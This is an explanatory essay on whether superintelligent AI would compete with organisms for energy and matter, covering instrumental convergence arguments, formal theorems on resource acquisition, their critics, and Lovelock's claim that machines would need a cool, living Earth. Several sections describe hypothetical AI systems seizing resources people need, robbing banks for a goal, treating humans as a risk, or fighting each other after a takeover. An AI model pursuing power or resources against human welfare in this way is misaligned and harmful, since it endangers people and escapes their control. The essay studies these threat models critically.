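# Would machine intelligence compete with living things for resources?

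## What organisms and computers take from their surroundings

People and other animals need food, water, oxygen and a narrow range of temperatures. Computers need electricity, a way to get rid of heat, and parts that only factories can make. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) would compete with living things for resources depends partly on how much these needs overlap and on what an AI system would use resources for.

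Companies currently decide how many computers to build and where, so a dispute over electricity between a data centre and a town is a dispute between people. The debate about competition concerns possible future AI systems that are more capable than people, act on their own goals, and have enough control over mines, factories and power stations to pursue those goals. Writers on the subject mostly agree that such machines would have different needs from organisms, but disagree about whether this is good news.

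The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argued that humans and AI systems would have no reason for violence because people can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, whereas AI systems could live anywhere in the universe. The science journalist Andréa Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering metabolism. Humans are heterotrophs, meaning that they have to consume other organisms to get energy. Morris argues that this is why humans habitually treat competition as zero-sum, so that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Machines do not have to eat other organisms, and she argues that they would pick up the habit only from the people who design and train AI models. Her paper is theoretical, and plants are a problem for its argument. A beech tree eats no other organism,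 yet it kills the seedlings beneath it by taking their light.

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen start from the same difference in their theory of substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical stuff a mind or agent runs on, such as living cells or silicon chips. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, an essay on how evolution might apply to AI, describes the artificial substrate as an assembly of stable, separate hardware parts whose chemistry differs from that of soft human tissue. According to the introduction *Substrate Needs Convergence*, machines able to sustain themselves would come under evolutionary pressure to expand, and in the long run they would make Earth uninhabitable for biological life.

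A comment on *What if Alignment is not enough*, a summary of the theory, explains why the difference in needs might matter so much. People who wreck the living world eventually wreck themselves, and knowing this makes them somewhat more careful. A machine that did not rely on the living world would lack that check, because it would keep running after the disaster killed humanity. The check is weak even for people (the same comment mentions past societies that ruined the places they lived in), but it is hard to deny that it exists.

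So a difference in needs can remove both a motive for fighting and a motive for restraint. Which effect matters more depends on what the needs are.

### A body's inputs

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, which averages just under 100 watts, the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. The brain uses about 20 of those watts. Anders Sandberg (2016) uses that figure in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* to work out the most computation a brain could do. Nearly all of the energy ends up as heat, which the body has to shed. Sandberg points out that the brain has little margin for cooling, since the blood that cools it is already at body temperature when it arrives.

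A person breathes air that is about one-fifth oxygen, drinks two or three litres of fresh water a day, and gets a small set of common elements from food. Oxygen, carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, calcium and phosphorus make up about 99 per cent of the body's mass. Core temperature has to stay within a few degrees of 37°C. Clothes and buildings let people live in more places by keeping the conditions next to the skin much the same.

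Organisms have to build themselves from the inside, which present computers do not do. Sandberg lists this among the basic limits of biology, along with cells' dependence on a particular kind of metabolism. Food provides both fuel and the raw material for new skin and blood, so a body uses the same inputs to run and to build itself. It has to do both at the temperature of living tissue.

### A computer's inputs

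A computer needs electricity to run and some means of carrying heat away, because almost all the energy that goes into a chip comes out as heat. It needs no food or oxygen, although a gas-fired power station that supplies it does use oxygen. Thijs Van de Graaf (2025) reports in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that the largest class of data centre draws tens of megawatts, as much as a small city, and that OpenAI and its partners are planning a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. At 100 watts per person, 5 gigawatts equals the rate at which 50 million people use food energy.

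Temperature affects computers mainly through the cost of cooling them. Van de Graaf mentions that Norway and Iceland advertise their cold climates to data-centre builders, who save energy on cooling there. Builders also choose Abu Dhabi, where they pay more for cooling. People face the same kind of trade-off with air conditioning, but within a much narrower range of temperatures.

Building a computer takes a longer and more unusual list of resources. Van de Graaf names silicon for the chips, gallium and germanium for advanced circuits, copper for cables and rare earths for cooling fans. A single advanced chip factory can use as much electricity as a small city, plus a lot of very pure water. Hardware also wears out, so replacement parts are always needed. A machine with electricity and cooling but no new parts would run for some years and then fail.

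Ellen claims in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* that AI hardware both withstands and needs a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies can bear. It is easy to accept that hardware withstands more, but the claim that it needs more fits manufacturing better than operation, because a computer runs well in a room where people are comfortable. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, and chipmakers do much of their work in vacuum chambers. They currently keep those conditions inside closed vessels, with people standing a few metres away.

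### Going without

A person survives without oxygen for minutes, without water for days and without food for weeks. Some organisms, such as seeds, bacterial spores and the microscopic animals called tardigrades, can suspend their activity and resume it later, and hibernating mammals can greatly slow theirs, but no adult human can stop and start again. Figures that Sandberg reports show that the brain uses much of its energy whether or not it is thinking: about 38 per cent goes to holding the resting voltage across the membranes of neurons and their supporting cells, while about 13 per cent goes to the firing of neurons.

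An operator can switch off a computer for a year and restart it with its programs and data intact. Storage decays, so someone has to recopy the data occasionally. An operator can also copy a program to other hardware, so the program can survive the destruction of one machine or a building full of them.

A person who gets well below 100 watts from food for long will die, and so has every reason to fight over the last of it. A shortage of electricity only delays a program, so machines seem better able to wait than people, at least as far as survival goes.

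An agent with a goal makes no progress while it is switched off, so it has a reason to protect its power supply even if an interruption would do it no lasting damage. Software also lacks the limits that slow the growth of human demand. One person can eat only so much, and a new adult takes about eighteen years to raise, so humanity's need for food grows slowly and predictably. A program has no equivalent of being full, and it can be copied in the time it takes to transfer a file, so its demand is limited by the amount of hardware available. Something similar already happens with human buyers. Van de Graaf expects growth in the use of chips and models to outpace improvements in their efficiency, an effect that economists call the Jevons paradox.

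### Wanting more than one needs, and harming without wanting

Much of the disagreement about machines and resources comes from using the word "need" for two things. Strictly, a need is an input without which something stops working or cannot be maintained. An instrumental demand is a desire for a resource beyond what is needed to keep running, because it helps achieve some other goal. A baker might need a loaf's worth of flour a day to stay alive but buys flour by the sack to make bread to sell, so we can't predict how much flour the baker orders from how much food the baker needs.

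Likewise, an AI system's needs might be tiny or quite unlike ours, but its instrumental demand could still be enormous if more energy and matter would serve its goals. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI able to collect the Sun's energy could also take the energy stored in plants and animals. This depends on the AI having goals that extra resources would advance and no particular regard for what it takes them from, not on whether it can digest anything.

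Rivalry is competition in which one party's use of a resource leaves less of it for the other. Van de Graaf describes a clear example in Arizona, where residents and technology companies have fought over whether scarce water should go to households or to data centres. Households cannot drink the water that evaporates in cooling towers. Rivalry can also arise between parties that share no direct input. People need food and computers need electricity, but *The Limits to AIs*, a commentary on machines as a competing species, observes that farms and solar panels both occupy land.

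Side-effect harm is damage that one party does to another's living conditions without wanting anything the other has. For example, exhaust from a power station gets into the lungs of people who live nearby, though the station's owner wants nothing from them. A commenter in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* expects that if an AI developed its industry as fast as possible, it would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally.

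The argument from different needs covers only rivalry over needs. If machines have no use for food or oxygen, they will not compete with people for either, which is a real reason for calm. But instrumental demand can still lead them to compete for land, water or energy, whatever they are made of. Different needs also don't prevent side-effect harm, and may well make it worse, since a machine that does not breathe has less reason to notice what it is doing to the air.

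### How much energy there is

Three quantities set the scale for any contest over energy. The unit is the terawatt (TW), a trillion watts.

| Flow of energy | Power | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy of all human bodies | about 0.8 TW | a little over 8 billion people at 100 watts each |
| Human industry, including transport and heating | about 20 TW | a year's supply of fuel and electricity, divided by the seconds in a year |
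| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 173,000 TW | 1,361 watts per square metre, over the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun |

The middle figure is based on the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), which puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), or an average of 19 TW. Fossil fuels made up 86 per cent of that supply, so industry runs mostly on energy from sunlight stored long ago.

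Human industry uses about 2,300 watts per person, more than twenty times the 100 watts that each person takes in as food. Some of the industrial energy meets bodily needs, through fertiliser, heating and clean water, but much of it is instrumental demand in the baker's sense. Humans are the only technological species we can study, and their metabolism would have been a very poor predictor of their energy use.

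Sunlight delivers about 9,000 times as much energy as industry uses, or about a year's worth every hour. Not all of it is spare, because sunlight warms the ground and the sea, drives the rain and grows nearly all food, and about 30 per cent of it reflects straight back into space. Machines could still expand a very long way before Earth ran short of energy, but that doesn't settle whether organisms could survive the expansion.

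### Four views

Predictions about where this leads fall into four camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hold that a sufficiently capable AI would want the energy and matter people depend on, whatever it is made of. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, they say such an AI would be unlikely to care about people even a little. The British scientist James Lovelock thought that electronic beings would also need a cool planet, and would keep organisms alive because organisms help to cool it. Landry and Ellen hold that selection would lead self-maintaining machines to create conditions that kill organic life, even if their makers had meant them to be harmless. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, like Tipler, expects the machines to leave. In a keynote speech covered in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he argued that AI systems will go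 into space because most resources are there, noting that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth.

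## The view that any capable agent wants energy and matter

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any capable agent would want energy and matter as means to its goals. The argument is older than today's AI systems, and its proponents mean it to cover any system that picks actions by how well they serve a goal.

### The premises

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that such systems would want space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because having more of them helps with almost any goal. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *Rational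 agents have universal drives* (2013), he argued that more computing power would improve the robot's search for moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors. The robot would therefore have a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and its goal would give it no reason not to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. Similarly, a machine could collect resources because they are useful for its other goals, without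 any urge to collect them.

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Most goals go better with more energy and matter.
2. Energy and matter are general-purpose, so agents with very different goals can use the same supplies.
3. People live among supplies that such an agent could use, and depend on some of them.
4. The agent's goals don't give it a strong enough reason to leave those supplies alone.

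If all four hold, a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to take the resources people depend on whenever it would gain more than it lost by doing so.

Bostrom argues that the usefulness of resources depends on technology. Sand is of little use to someone who can't make chips. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into faster computers, spare copies of itself or defences, and he thinks such projects could easily use up more than one planet. He also expects collecting resources in space to become so easy that even a small benefit would justify the effort.

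The premise about the agent's goals draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a very intelligent machine could care only about calculating the digits of pi. Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us* repeats Yudkowsky's best-known line, that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

The argument does not depend on what the agent needs to keep running. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, an online answer accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that people dig enormous pit mines without living underground, and make silage (fermented grass) for their cattle without eating it. An AI system that cared only about events inside computers would still want matter to build more computers and energy to run and cool them.

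### A formal version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) stated the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They admit that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious, but the theorems are still useful because they show exactly which assumptions the argument needs.

In their model the universe consists of *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ and the agent chooses an action for it. The action and the current state together determine the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources, *R*, which it can divide among the regions, and what it allots to a region determines which actions it can take there. Doing nothing is always possible and needs no resources. Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones, so the pool changes like this:

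*R* at the next step = resources the agent held back + resources that come out of the regions

"Resources" include not only fuel and metal but also technologies, which make new actions possible, and whatever an agent needs to travel to a distant region.

The agent gives each region a score that depends only on the region's final state, and adds the scores up:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

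The agent then follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each plan would lead to, everything is finite, and regions affect one another only through the pool of resources. The agent also sits outside the universe it acts on, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent threats to it only crudely.

The theorems use two definitions. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in a region that always returns the resources the agent put in and at least once produces new ones. Their example is a solar panel, which takes energy to build but later collects more. (Strictly, the panel has to pay for itself within a single time step, because the definition requires every action to return what went into it.)

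Benson-Tilsen and Soares first prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and what they call a "cheap lunch" there doesn't interfere with its best plan, then some best plan includes taking new resources from that region.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which the agent must take resources from a region. Let *u* be the best score the agent could get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose a cheap lunch in region *i* would supply what the agent needs for a plan that scores more than *u* in those other regions. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every best plan takes resources from it. This is because a plan that takes nothing from region *i* scores at most *u* elsewhere, and region *i* contributes the same score whatever happens there, so the plan that uses the cheap lunch has a higher total score.

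A third theorem covers an agent that does care about region *i*. Let Δ*u* be the difference between its scores for the best and worst states of the region. If the extra resources would allow a score above *u* + Δ*u* elsewhere, every best plan still takes resources from region *i*. Caring about a region therefore protects it only if the agent cares enough to outweigh what it could gain by using the region's resources elsewhere.

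### A worked case

Some invented numbers show how the choice can change. Suppose people live in a region where the agent could use up 1 unit of resources to take 5, and each unit is worth one point when used elsewhere.

| Situation | Net gain from acting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| It is indifferent and nobody resists | 5 − 1 = 4 | Takes the resources |
| Resistance raises the cost to 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Leaves the region alone |
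| Nobody resists, but it values leaving the region alone at 2 | 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 | Takes the resources |
| Nobody resists, but it values leaving the region alone at 4.5 | 5 − 1 − 4.5 = −0.5 | Leaves the region alone |
| Force costs 6, but people will sell the 5 units for 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Buys them |

If nobody resists, the agent will leave the region alone as long as it values doing so at more than 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite two earlier writers, Waser and Hall, who argued that intelligent systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. The purchase in the last row fits that view, but in the model the argument holds only while trade yields more than force. It fails if the agent becomes powerful enough to take the 5 units by spending 1, instead of buying them for 3.

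The table also shows a flaw in Tipler's reassurance that machines have the rest of the universe to live in. If a second region offers 5 million units, the agent wants those too, but it can still gain 4 from the first region. To conclude that it would leave the first region alone, one has to show that going there uses up more than it brings in, or that the agent can't go to both and prefers the second.

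Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that an agent would use more resources exploiting Earth than it would gain. They put sunlight at around 10 million joules per square metre of land per day, and the chemical energy in living things at around 100 million joules for an average square metre of land. Living things on all the world's land would therefore hold about 1.5 × 10²² joules, enough to power human industry for 25 years at its present rate. But an agent could burn that energy only once, and it equals only about ten days of sunlight on the same land. Living things are therefore worth something as fuel, but the land under them would soon be worth more as a place to collect sunlight.

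A second toy model, the Bit Universe, shows what happens when an agent keeps acting. Each region is a row of bits, which can be 0, 1 or X (used up). The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X, and can use a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others.

In a simple example, two regions have three bits each. People live in the first, which reads 101, and they like it that way. The second reads 000. An agent that gives the first region no weight burns all three of that region's bits and uses the energy to turn the second region into 111. An agent that gives the first region more weight than the second burns two bits in the second region instead. It uses one unit of energy to turn the first region into 111 and the other unit on the remaining bit in the second. The people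 lose 101 in both cases. Even an agent that cares a lot about their region remakes it to suit its own scoring, so people would need it to care about the right things.

### Goals that need little

The main theorem applies only if extra resources make a better score possible. They don't if the agent has already done everything it wants to do. Many useful tasks are small, so the theorem's conclusion seems easy to avoid.

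Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It could use more resources to check, then to check the checking equipment, and so on. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if using resources doesn't sacrifice anything the agent cares about, a tiny benefit is enough reason to continue.

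This reply is clever but rather fragile. Suppose the count has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. After five recounts, the chance of error is one in a hundred million. A very slight preference for leaving other people's things alone, or for stopping, would then outweigh another recount. Whether endless recounting serves the goal also depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin explains in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* why Bostrom's argument needs an account of this. The paperclip case does show that a machine with a modest goal may still want a lot of energy and matter, so giving machines modest tasks doesn't guarantee that they will be safe.

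Another proposal is to build agents that *satisfice*, meaning that they carry out any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon. They worry that "good enough" excludes very little. For example, building a second, more powerful agent that pursues the goal without limit would also be good enough, and a satisficer has no particular reason either to choose that plan or to avoid it.

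Aversion to risk could also restrain an agent. If an attempt to seize the region that yields a net gain of 4 had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong and losing the agent another 30 units, the expected gain would fall to 1. An agent that cares only about averages would still go ahead, but a sufficiently cautious one would not. However, caution can also be a reason to seize resources or attack people. Bostrom lists backup systems and defences among the uses of extra resources, and *But why would the AI kill us* argues that people who have built one superintelligence might build another that endangers the first. An agent that is very afraid of losing what it has may decide that people are the risk. So risk aversion makes people safer only if attacking them looks more dangerous than leaving them alone.

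### What a random goal would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the thesis more directly. He separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources would be useful to an agent, and that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If an AI system's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to stockpile resources on the way to the shop would be irrational.

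Gallow then asks what to expect from a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we know nothing about its desires. He describes desires as a function that gives every possible way the world could turn out a number, higher for outcomes that Sia likes more. He samples this function at random, with three conditions:

- No outcome has a higher expected score than any other.
- A score is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as below it.
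- Knowing how much Sia likes some outcomes says nothing about how much it likes the rest.

Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected score. Gallow proves that, given any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, Sia can be biased towards actions that leave less to chance. He also finds biases towards keeping its present desires and towards keeping more choices open for later. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

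The result depends on treating every possible outcome separately. How much a randomly sampled Sia likes a world with a million paperclips is unrelated to how much it would like a world with a million and one. Goals that people would recognise are more patterned. Someone who wants more diseases cured, more theorems proved or more profit can nearly always use more energy. The Bit Universe agent strips regions of resources because it has a goal of this kind. A defender of the argument can reply that developers will build systems with patterned goals, because those are the useful ones.

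I think that reply works, but it narrows the claim from "any capable agent" to "any capable agent with an open-ended goal of a familiar kind". How common such agents will be depends on how people train them. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses decision theory and reaches an intermediate conclusion. He finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that it may not help us predict very much.

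Gallow's result also leaves a danger from random desires, whether or not they favour collecting resources. He proves that when Sia's desires are sampled at random, and it cares about which of *n* actions it takes as well as what follows, each action has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. If one of four available actions would ruin humanity, Sia would have at least a 1 in 8 chance of taking it.

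### What designers could change

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) objects that most of what is frightening about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model comes from its assumptions. We already knew that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. Thorstad compares this to his own treatment of coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him and which he grinds up every morning. In the Bit Universe, somebody has to choose how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live. Thorstad says the designers could make that weight large, and the agent would then move resources into the human region rather than out of it.

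He suggests other simple fixes. Designers could cap how much the agent can value any outcome. They could also have it estimate the probability that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, then discount the action accordingly or ignore it if the probability is below some threshold. He complains that the model's agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent any reason against doing so.

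Part of this has an answer within the model, where a large weight isn't enough, as the example of the people who liked 101 shows. For real machines, *But why would the AI kill us* treats getting an AI system to care about people as a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, and says that even a little concern would be almost as hard to instil as everything we want. If that is right, Thorstad's fixes, though easy to write into a toy model, are hard to put into a trained system. For instance, the estimate of what people would call catastrophic would have to stay accurate for plans unlike any that people have judged before.

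Thorstad is right that such difficulties need a separate argument. The theorems take the agent's values as given, so they show what an indifferent machine would do but don't establish how likely we are to build one.

### How much it would take, and when

Even for an indifferent agent, the main theorem guarantees only that every best plan takes something from the region. One solar panel on one roof or a purchase at the market price would satisfy it. The stripped regions come from the Bit Universe, where each additional 1 is worth as much as the last and there is nearly always another 0 to change. An agent whose interest in resources declined quickly might take a little and stop.

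This gap matters because the frightening conclusion depends on how far an agent would go. Thorstad distinguishes pursuing a goal from pursuing it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Most people want some money, but few rob banks for it and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without obliterating its rivals, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to their people's welfare. How much weight an AI system would need to give to human welfare depends on how much it would have to give up to spare people.

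The model is even less informative about timing. Its agent scores only the final state, so it has no preference between taking a region's resources at the first step and at the last, unless it needs them in between. Omohundro gives two reasons to hurry. An agent that gets resources sooner can use them for longer and can keep others from getting them. Bostrom argues that an agent may do better to wait and put its effort into something else first if it lacks the technology to collect resources efficiently or turn them into anything useful. He adds that other powerful agents complicate the matter in ways nobody fully understands.

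A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* thinks that a machine society as a whole would gain very little by rushing to take resources, but that one AI system fighting another might gain a great deal from a lead of a couple of days. He thinks systems at war would seize whatever was nearest, including what people need to live, and considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

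## The view that machines would need a cool, living Earth

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, regions affect one another only through a shared pool of resources, but the regions of a real planet also share an atmosphere. If forests and plankton keep the air cool enough for machines, an agent that uses those organisms for fuel will overheat its own surroundings. It therefore has a reason to leave them alone, even if it cares nothing about them.

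James Lovelock, a chemist who died in 2022, based *Novacene* (2019), an optimistic book about AI, on this point. The title is his name for an age in which the most intelligent beings on Earth are "cyborgs", by which he meant self-sufficient beings made entirely of engineered materials. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from the book, Lovelock (2020) told readers not to fear cyborgs because, "initially at least", they would need people and the whole organic world to keep the climate cool.

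Lovelock's argument starts from the Sun, which brightens as it ages. He thought that organisms had kept Earth from overheating by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, and that without them the planet would be far hotter. According to Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, Lovelock believed that neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate more than about 50°C. In his view, machines that understood this would protect the organisms that cool the planet.

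In another extract, *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock gave a physical reason for a limit of about 47°C. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat and evaporates more of the sea. Past a certain temperature, he argued, this process would run away until Earth resembled Venus, and even silicon-based minds could not live there. Although the Sun brightens slowly, he thought it was a concern now because Earth's cooling system is old and working near its limit. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption that the planet would once have survived might disable that system, and a cooler planet would be better able to withstand one.

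### Gaia and Daisyworld

Lovelock developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that organisms regulate the climate, with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. Lovelock and Watson (1982) described it as the idea that Earth's climate and surface chemistry are kept at an optimum "by and for the biosphere". Critics objected that natural selection could not produce such a system, because it favours organisms that leave more offspring than their neighbours, and looking after the planet does not give an organism that advantage.

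Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, described an imaginary planet whose temperature stays steady although nothing on it plans ahead. Daisyworld has no clouds, almost no greenhouse effect and only two kinds of plant. Black daisies reflect 25 per cent of the sunlight that hits them, white daisies 75 per cent and bare ground 50 per cent. Both kinds grow at a rate that depends on the temperature *T* where they stand:

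growth rate = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − *T*)²

The daisies grow fastest at 22.5°C and stop growing at 5°C and 40°C. With Watson and Lovelock's values, ground under black daisies is 10°C warmer than ground under white ones. A colour spreads if its growth rate, multiplied by the share of fertile ground still bare, exceeds a death rate of 0.3; otherwise it shrinks.

When neither colour is spreading or shrinking, both must be growing at the same rate, because they share the same bare ground and the same death rate. Two patches 10°C apart can do this only if they are equally far from the optimum, with the black daisies at 27.5°C and the white at 17.5°C. A brighter sun pushes the black daisies further above the optimum and brings the white ones closer to it. The white daisies spread, the planet reflects more light, and it cools until the two temperatures return to their old values. The equations give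 these results:

| Brightness of the sun (1 = standard) | Planet with no daisies | Planet with both colours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 5°C | 26°C |
| 1.00 | 27°C | 22°C |
| 1.36 | 51°C | 19°C |

The living planet gets cooler as its sun brightens. Once the sun is too bright for black daisies, white ones survive alone for a while, then die out suddenly, and the temperature jumps. The white daisies cannot return until the sun has dimmed to well below the brightness that killed them. Lovelock feared a sudden failure of this kind on Earth.

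Watson and Lovelock also changed the model so that white clouds formed over the black daisies, which made these daisies cool the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies went extinct, but the black ones still kept the temperature steady. This works because growth peaks at a certain temperature, so life that heats or cools the planet too far slows its own spread.

Daisyworld shows that regulation without foresight is possible, but not that Earth works this way, and Watson and Lovelock warned readers that they were not modelling Earth. Some living processes on Earth destabilise the climate. For instance, microbes in thawing permafrost release methane, which causes more warming. Watson later moved away from the idea that a living planet naturally regulates its climate, as Meehan Crist recounts in the London Review of Books' *our cyborg progeny*. He suggested that complex life could only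 have evolved on a planet whose climate had stayed steady, so we would find ourselves on such a planet whether or not life usually keeps climates steady.

### How hot a lifeless Earth would be

The weathering of rock also helps regulate Earth's temperature. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, rain dissolves some of it, and the rainwater reacts with silicate rocks. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where they form calcium carbonate on the sea floor. The sea floor eventually sinks into the mantle, where heat frees the carbon dioxide for volcanoes to release again. Silicate rock weathers faster in warm conditions, so when Earth warms, weathering removes more carbon dioxide and cools the planet. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, say that this cycle regulates carbon dioxide over about half a million years.

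The cycle could run without life, but organisms speed it up. Lovelock and Watson pointed out that soil bacteria keep the carbon dioxide around buried rock at 10 to 40 times its level in the air. They estimated that without life the gas would build up until the planet was 20 to 25°C warmer. The present average is about 15°C, so the new average would be 35 to 40°C. That would be terrible for people but still below the temperature that Lovelock thought machines could not survive.

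Other estimates vary widely. *A Biotic Habitable Zone* (2023) cites Schwartzman and Volk's estimate that a lifeless Earth would be up to 45°C warmer, which would take it past Lovelock's limit. Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues simulated an Earth that never had life, from its core to its atmosphere, in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026). After 4.5 billion simulated years, their model matched 19 measured features of the pre-industrial planet, including an average temperature of about 14°C. They calibrated the model to the real Earth, so it shows that a cool, lifeless Earth is possible, but not that it is likely.

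Any such warming would also be slow. If machines killed every organism tomorrow, the carbon in plants and soils could warm the planet by a few degrees as it burned or rotted, but the loss of biological weathering would take hundreds of thousands of years to have its full effect.

### What electronics can stand

Lovelock's limit fits bodies much better than computers. In the 1940s he and a colleague tested how hot their own skin could get before it was damaged, and a copper rod at 50°C burned them in a minute. Manufacturers rate ordinary commercial chips for surroundings of up to 70°C, industrial chips up to 85°C and many car chips up to 125°C. The silicon in a busy data-centre processor is often hotter than 60°C even in a cool room.

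Hot surroundings make chips harder to cool. Suppose a chip has to stay below 90°C and sheds heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than its surroundings. If the surroundings are at 15°C, the difference is 75°C. At 50°C, it is only 40°C, so the same equipment removes about half as much heat. The operator could run the chip more slowly or buy more cooling equipment.

Data-centre builders already choose fairly warm water for cooling, because outdoor air can then carry the heat away without refrigeration. In May 2025 the server maker Supermicro announced a cooling system that accepts water at up to 45°C, and in January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its next AI servers could also use 45°C water. On a planet averaging 50°C, such a system would need changes, since the outdoor air would be hotter than the water. But this is a matter of cost, and the poles would still be cooler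 than the average.

Silicon carbide circuits can work at temperatures that ruin ordinary silicon chips. In tests reported in 2018, engineers at NASA's Glenn Research Center ran such circuits for 60 days in a chamber that reproduced the surface conditions of Venus, at about 460°C and more than 90 times Earth's air pressure. The tests show that electronics has no general limit near 50°C, but the circuits were far too simple to run a modern AI system. They had a couple of hundred transistors at most, whereas a leading AI chip has more than a hundred billion.

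Lovelock's better argument is that Earth could enter a runaway greenhouse. The threshold is uncertain, but 47°C looks too low. In one case that Haqq-Misra and Wolf consider, carbon dioxide stays constant while the Sun brightens, and Earth's average temperature takes about 190 million years to rise from 50°C to 65°C. Lovelock and Watson's paper mentions a suggestion that the early Earth, under a dimmer Sun, had a surface temperature of 52 to 72°C. If so, Earth kept its oceans at those temperatures. Haqq-Misra and Wolf find that Earth comes close to losing its oceans at the hottest dates in their study, so the danger Lovelock described is real but further off than he thought.

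### Mirrors instead of forests

Even if machines needed a cool planet, they might not need organisms to cool it. Lovelock told Appleyard, the journalist who helped him finish the book, that silicon life could not maintain the planet alone. But in the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he suggested that cyborgs might put up mirrors to reduce the sunlight reaching Earth, and said such projects would be well within their ability.

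Keeping Earth cool would take only modest changes for beings that capable. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's study, the Sun is about 10 per cent brighter a billion years from now. Raising the share of sunlight that Earth reflects from 30 to a little over 36 per cent would keep the heat it absorbs at the present level. A shade in space could do the same by blocking about 9 per cent of the light. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed blocking 1.8 per cent with a cloud of thin discs between Earth and the Sun, with a total mass of about 20 million tonnes. That would offset nearly 200 million years of brightening.

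Lovelock's defenders can reply that Angel's discs would each need replacing after about fifty years, whereas plankton reproduce without help. A careful machine would not destroy a working cooling system before it had tested a substitute. But it would have reason to start developing one, because an agent is safer when it does not depend on something it cannot fully control.

Tom Chivers, reviewing the book for UnHerd, asked what would stop such powerful machines from removing the inconveniently warm atmosphere or turning the whole planet into memory banks and processors. Lovelock's argument is strongest for machines that could run the planet but not rebuild it.

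### The slow Sun

The Sun brightens by about 1 per cent every 100 million years. In the roughly eighty years since engineers built the first electronic computers, it has brightened by about one part in a hundred million. Its output varies by far more than that, roughly 0.1 per cent, over each eleven-year solar cycle.

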